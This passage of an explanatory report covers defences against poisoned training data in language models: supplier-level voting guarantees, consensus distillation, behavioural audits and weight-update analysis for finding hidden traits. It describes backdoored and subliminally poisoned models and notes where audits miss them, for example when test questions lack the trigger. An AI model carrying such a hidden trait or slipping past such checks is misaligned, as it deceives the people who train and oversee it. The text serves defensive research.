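A guarantee that covers up to 249 poisoned examples does not cover a supplier who delivers 5,000. The same mathematics can cover this case if the team assigns data to parts by supplier instead of by example. One bad supplier then changes at most one vote, however much data it provides. With 50 suppliers and a vote of 38 to 12, the answer would stay the same even if 12 or 13 suppliers were bad. The guarantee depends on knowing who supplied what, so signed provenance records strengthen it.

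Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use a related method that leaves users with only one model to run. They fine-tune one model per source, then have these models jointly write new answers to all the training questions. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability any model gives it, and the program rescales the results to add up to one. If one supplier's model gives one brand of chain oil a probability of 60% and another's gives it 2%, the brand gets 2% before rescaling. They then train a new model on these answers.

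In tests with deliberate poison, subliminal preferences and bad medical advice, the final model kept what the sources had in common and mostly lost the unwanted behaviour. The method provides no bound like Levine and Feizi's, and it assumes that more sources teach the wanted skill than teach any single unwanted behaviour. Suppliers who all collect text from the same web pages could break that assumption by passing on the same planted comments.

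### What testing the trained model can add

Testing the finished model can reveal effects that were invisible in the data. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another model to judge the answers. The judge flagged something odd in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions were much less effective against the backdoored version of the attack because they rarely contained the trigger.

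Such tests take much less computation than training, and a failure can be a reason to stop a release or search the data. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, especially if the attacker knows the test questions.

Another approach looks at how training changed the weights. Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model separately on several varied datasets from one suspect teacher. Each run produces an update, the difference between the final and starting weights. Skills such as coding should appear strongly in some updates and weakly in others, while a hidden trait should appear about equally in all of them. The method estimates the trait's direction as

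û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average update and S measures how the updates vary. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the directions on which the datasets disagree.

The team can then exaggerate that direction in the model to see its effect. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the exaggerated models started mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, so nobody had to know in advance which animal to look for. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

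The calculation always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher. The tested traits were animal preferences that showed up in ordinary conversation, but a backdoor might not show up, even when exaggerated, unless a test question contained its trigger.
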